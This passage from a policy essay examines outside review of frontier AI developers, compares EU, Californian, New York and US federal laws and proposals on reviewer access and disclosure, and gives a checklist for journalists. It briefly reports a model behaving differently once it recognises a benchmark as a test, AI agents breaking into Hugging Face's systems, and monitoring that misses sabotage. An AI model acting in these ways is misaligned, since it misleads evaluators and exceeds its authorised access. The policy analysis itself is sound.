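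Shared methods have a similar effect. If three teams use the same benchmark and the model recognizes it as a test, its behavior can mislead all three in the same way. The same goes for reviewers who use the same AI model to read their transcripts. Teams would do better to use different methods, with one testing the model, another reading logs of real work, and a third interviewing staff.

Reviewers may also have ties to each other. METR partners with the UK AI Security Institute, gives technical help to the European AI Office, and belongs to a consortium run by NIST, the parent agency of the American institute. Such ties do not make the reviewers' findings wrong, but they make agreement between them somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected reviewers. Agreement is stronger evidence if the reviewers have opposite motives, for instance if a developer's paid consultant and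 one of its harshest critics both conclude that a safeguard works.

Overlap matters less when the finding is a specific flaw that anyone with access can reproduce. If one team demonstrates a way around a safeguard, the flaw exists even if ten others missed it, so counting the teams that found it would mislead a reader.

Adding reviewers can even leave a reader less informed. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, under some conditions, if hiding information hurts a source, one source's openness encourages the others to be open. But if disclosing information hurts a source, each may disclose less because others are disclosing too, and the reader can end up knowing less than before. Reviewers of AI systems could be harmed either way, since a cover-up could ruin their reputation and a critical report could lose them access.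 To stop them from leaving the bad news to each other, a developer or funder could give each reviewer its own question and require a public answer.

### A checklist for journalists and legislators

1. **Ask how many reviews there were.** The developer should be able to list every outside review it began in the past year, including those that ended without a report. The number alone gives away no trade secret.
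2. **Ask what the reviewer would have seen if there had been a problem.** If it would probably have seen the same thing, the report is not reassuring. The number of test runs and the records it requested but did not get are good places to start.
3. **Ask for the written terms.** Find out who could stop or change the report, and whether bad news could have turned into good news or only into silence.
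4. **Compare the finding with the reviewer's motives.** Give more weight to a friend's criticism and an alarmist's reassurance.
5. **Check what the conclusion covers.** It may apply only to an older model, or to the developer's argument and not to the danger.
6. **Count sources of evidence instead of signatures.** Ask reviewers who agree whether they saw different records and used different methods.
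7. **Ask what would change the reviewer's mind.** Write down the answer and the date, and come back to it after the next incident.

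## Laws and proposals that would give reviewers rights

A developer can refuse to answer any question on that checklist, because few laws require it to give reviewers access or publish their findings. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to change this. Their laws and proposals differ mainly in who picks the reviewer, what the reviewer can demand to see, what the public can read, who can redact the findings, and what happens if a developer refuses to comply.

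### Europe's power to demand a model

Of the laws compared here, the European Union's AI Act gives outsiders the strongest right of access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market, its AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can also ask for the source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

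The Act does much less for readers. The Commission has no duty to publish what an evaluation finds, and its officials must protect trade secrets. A developer might therefore fix a dangerous model after a European evaluation without the public hearing about the danger.

A voluntary code of practice adds some detail, and most large Western developers have signed its safety chapter, though Meta declined in 2025. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they have searched for evaluators and found none. They choose the evaluators themselves. They must send the Commission a full report on the model and publish a summary if that is necessary to deal with the risk, but they can first remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

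The Commission has only begun to use its powers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI informed the AI Office and the public, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The Commission will largely decide how much of those investigations the public can read.

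### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish information about safety but gives reviewers no right to see anything more. A developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including how far it used outside evaluators, though it doesn't have to use any. Every three months it must send a state emergency office a summary, which the public does not see, of the risks from models it uses internally. The developer can redact what it publishes but has to describe and justify the cuts. Each violation can cost it up to $1 million.

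The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in California law. Goyal and colleagues point out that it did not trigger the state's reporting duty, which mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely resembles California's law. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but neither law requires an outside reviewer. A bill in the New York State Legislature, with a matching Senate version, would add a "third party verifier", hired by the developer, to check that the developer follows its own framework.

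### The executive order and the White House accord

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government testing of leading models up to 30 days before release. The framework for these tests is still secret, so only the government learns from them.

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

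1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and ensures that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

An independent committee could act quickly on bad news, and a company has less reason to keep secrets from its own directors than from the public. But directors answer to shareholders, and the accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

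### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give reviewers legal rights. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One sponsor has since pushed to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

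The bill would require two kinds of review. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models the company used only internally, and would report at least every six months.

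Developers would pick and pay both reviewers, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. But the bill has rough counterparts to two of the reforms that worked there. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department, who would license the IVOs, could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give it a reason to report problems, though only if it expected someone to discover the failure later.

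An IVO could demand access, without redactions, to any records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for its work, and its report would have to describe any important limits on that access. It would send the report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no formal chance to soften it before the government read it.

The public would depend more on the developer, which would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The permitted redactions include trade secrets and "risk-prevention mechanisms", and the second category could be very broad. For example, if an IVO found that a company's monitoring missed sabotage, the IVO could hardly explain why without describing a risk-prevention mechanism. The under secretary could review a redaction only if the under secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general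 thought it went too far. The bill gives the IVO no right to ask for a review.

Some of the most urgent findings would reach only officials and the developer. If new evidence overturned an earlier reassuring report, the IVO would have seven days to tell the under secretary and the developer. But the duty to publish covers only the regular reports, so the public could go on relying on the old one for months. That duty also doesn't cover the IVO's opinion on whether the developer's planned fixes are adequate. The bill also exempts these documents from freedom-of-information requests.

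A developer that refused access would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day it refused. This could hurt a company near the revenue threshold, which takes in about $4.6 million a day, but not a much bigger one. For a company with annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. The American penalty for a single violation would take about four years to reach that amount.

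The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with a right to a hearing and court review (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). In commentary on a related bill by the same two sponsors, the Institute for Law and AI argues that legislation is overdue because the government now relies on powers that were not designed for AI and give companies no due process.

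In exchange, states could no longer impose new requirements for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists laws in California, New York and Illinois among the targets. The federal bill improves on California's law in one respect, since it treats losing control of a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident. But incident reports would be confidential, and Congress would get only anonymized totals.

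### Proposals from industry and researchers

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal would let the government block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks. In an essay published at the same time, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that the president's order should have required tests for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

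Amodei proposed another plan for legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait could particularly help reviewers, who now often publish too late to influence a company's decision.

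Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a standards body for the industry. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the talks began before Amodei called for a slowdown in September. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) says the body would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a similar body in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers police themselves under government supervision. Developers would probably give more access to a body they had set up themselves, but outsiders would have less reason to believe it.

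Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that would supervise reviewers, not developers. The government would have the final say over its standards. They also want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good the audits are. These assessments might help a reader choose between two auditors who disagreed.

### The answers side by side

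| Scheme | Who picks the reviewer | What it may see | What the public gets | Who can remove text | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission | Documents, the model, source code | No guaranteed report | The Commission | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; limits on sale |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The developer | Enough to test the model | Summaries, where the risk requires them | The developer | It must show another way that it obeys the Act |
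| California's SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, if it wants one | Whatever the developer allows | The developer's framework and model reports | The developer, with reasons | No penalty for refusing a reviewer |
| US executive order (voluntary) | The government | Models up to 30 days before release | No guaranteed report | The government | No penalty in the order |
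| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer | Enough to check its controls | No guaranteed report; findings go to the board | The developer | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Anything reasonably necessary | Redacted regular reports | The developer, subject to official review | Up to $1 million a day per violation |
| Anthropic's and Amodei's proposals | The developer | "Employee-like access" for embedded evaluators | Test summaries, risk reports and evaluators' key findings | Evaluators control their own key findings | The government could block a release or training run |
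| Industry standards body (under discussion) | The body does the tests | Models before release | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| "Auditor of auditors" (proposal) | The developer, from accredited auditors | More at higher assurance levels | A summary or redacted report | The auditor and the developer | The auditor draws an adverse conclusion |

The schemes that guarantee the most public disclosure are mostly not the ones that give reviewers the firmest right of access. California guarantees publication only of documents that developers write about themselves. The European Commission can see nearly everything but might tell the public nothing. The FRONTIER Act is the most serious attempt to inform both reviewers and the public, although officials would still get a much fuller account than the public.

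### Capture, cost and leaks

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers, so they may welcome rules that burden smaller rivals. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but this is weak evidence for or against Sacks's charge, since a company might support a law because it is good for the public, bad for competitors or both.

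The bill's thresholds make it hard to use against small firms, but the reviewers could be captured. There are roughly five frontier developers, so a reviewer that offended one could lose about a fifth of its possible clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with so few companies to assess, the government could do the work itself, perhaps faster. That would remove the commercial pressure but increase political pressure, which is a concern because the White House has influence over the American institute.

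The objection about cost to small firms is weak. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says that it targets only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), though start-ups might reasonably fear a rule that covered every AI company. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs at most $600,000. That is about 0.2% of AI spending at the smallest company that would need a yearly audit. Smaller developers of frontier models would have to publish reports on new models and report incidents, but not hire an auditor.

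The FRONTIER Act's thresholds may exempt too much. A developer needs an auditor only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending limits. A company that spent $20 billion on a powerful model and used it only internally might have almost no revenue, and so would need no outside reviewer. Anthropic's June proposal avoids this by covering a company that exceeds either limit. The under secretary could raise the Act's thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could remove this exemption.

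Deeper access also increases the number of people who could leak secrets. Developers could require auditors to work on their premises and restrict note-taking, but an auditor without notes would find it hard to defend a disputed finding later. For IVOs, the bill requires that such restrictions be reasonable and narrow. Its rules for handling the finished reports are less carefully written. Under one clause, participating state attorneys general receive the redacted version, but another clause seems to entitle them to the full one. If dozens of states took part, a single report could be held by dozens of offices with very different computer security. States could instead read the full report on a secure federal system.

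### False assurance and a young science

A weak audit can be worse than none if it makes customers or officials relax. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, including a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. Otherwise, testing could become a "checkbox exercise".

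The Institute for Security and Technology similarly criticizes a proposal for CAISI to test every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore miss deadlines and let models through untested, while companies could still cite a federal testing regime.

It is unclear how far the FRONTIER Act avoids this. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favor of the bill, says that if an IVO finds a product too dangerous, an attorney general can ask a court to block it. But the violations listed in the July text include refusing access and failing to report, but not ignoring an IVO's advice. The under secretary could write rules that require some fixes. Without such rules, a developer could perhaps publish a damning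 report and change nothing, unless the risk was imminent enough for an emergency order.

The hardest objection to answer is that the science is too young for standards. Under the bill, an IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose it estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model contributes to a disaster. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, the expected toll is one death, which the benefits of a popular product could easily outweigh. If it would kill everyone, the expected toll is about 8 million deaths. IVOs currently have no test that can determine which of these figures is closer to the truth, or whether the chance is really 1 in 1,000.

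The Washington Examiner piece uses this objection to argue for licensing private verifiers, since the government cannot run tests that do not exist yet. Competing organizations might well invent better tests than one agency would, but this is a better reason to pay for research than to let anyone certify a model in the meantime. The yearly compliance audit is easier to justify because it checks only whether the company did what it promised.

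As a partial answer to the harder questions, Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true, for instance when a developer gives a model new tools. Legislators could also wait for better science, but the FRONTIER Act already includes a long delay. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first license to retain an IVO. Even if Congress passed the bill now, the first compulsory assessment might not begin until mid-2028.
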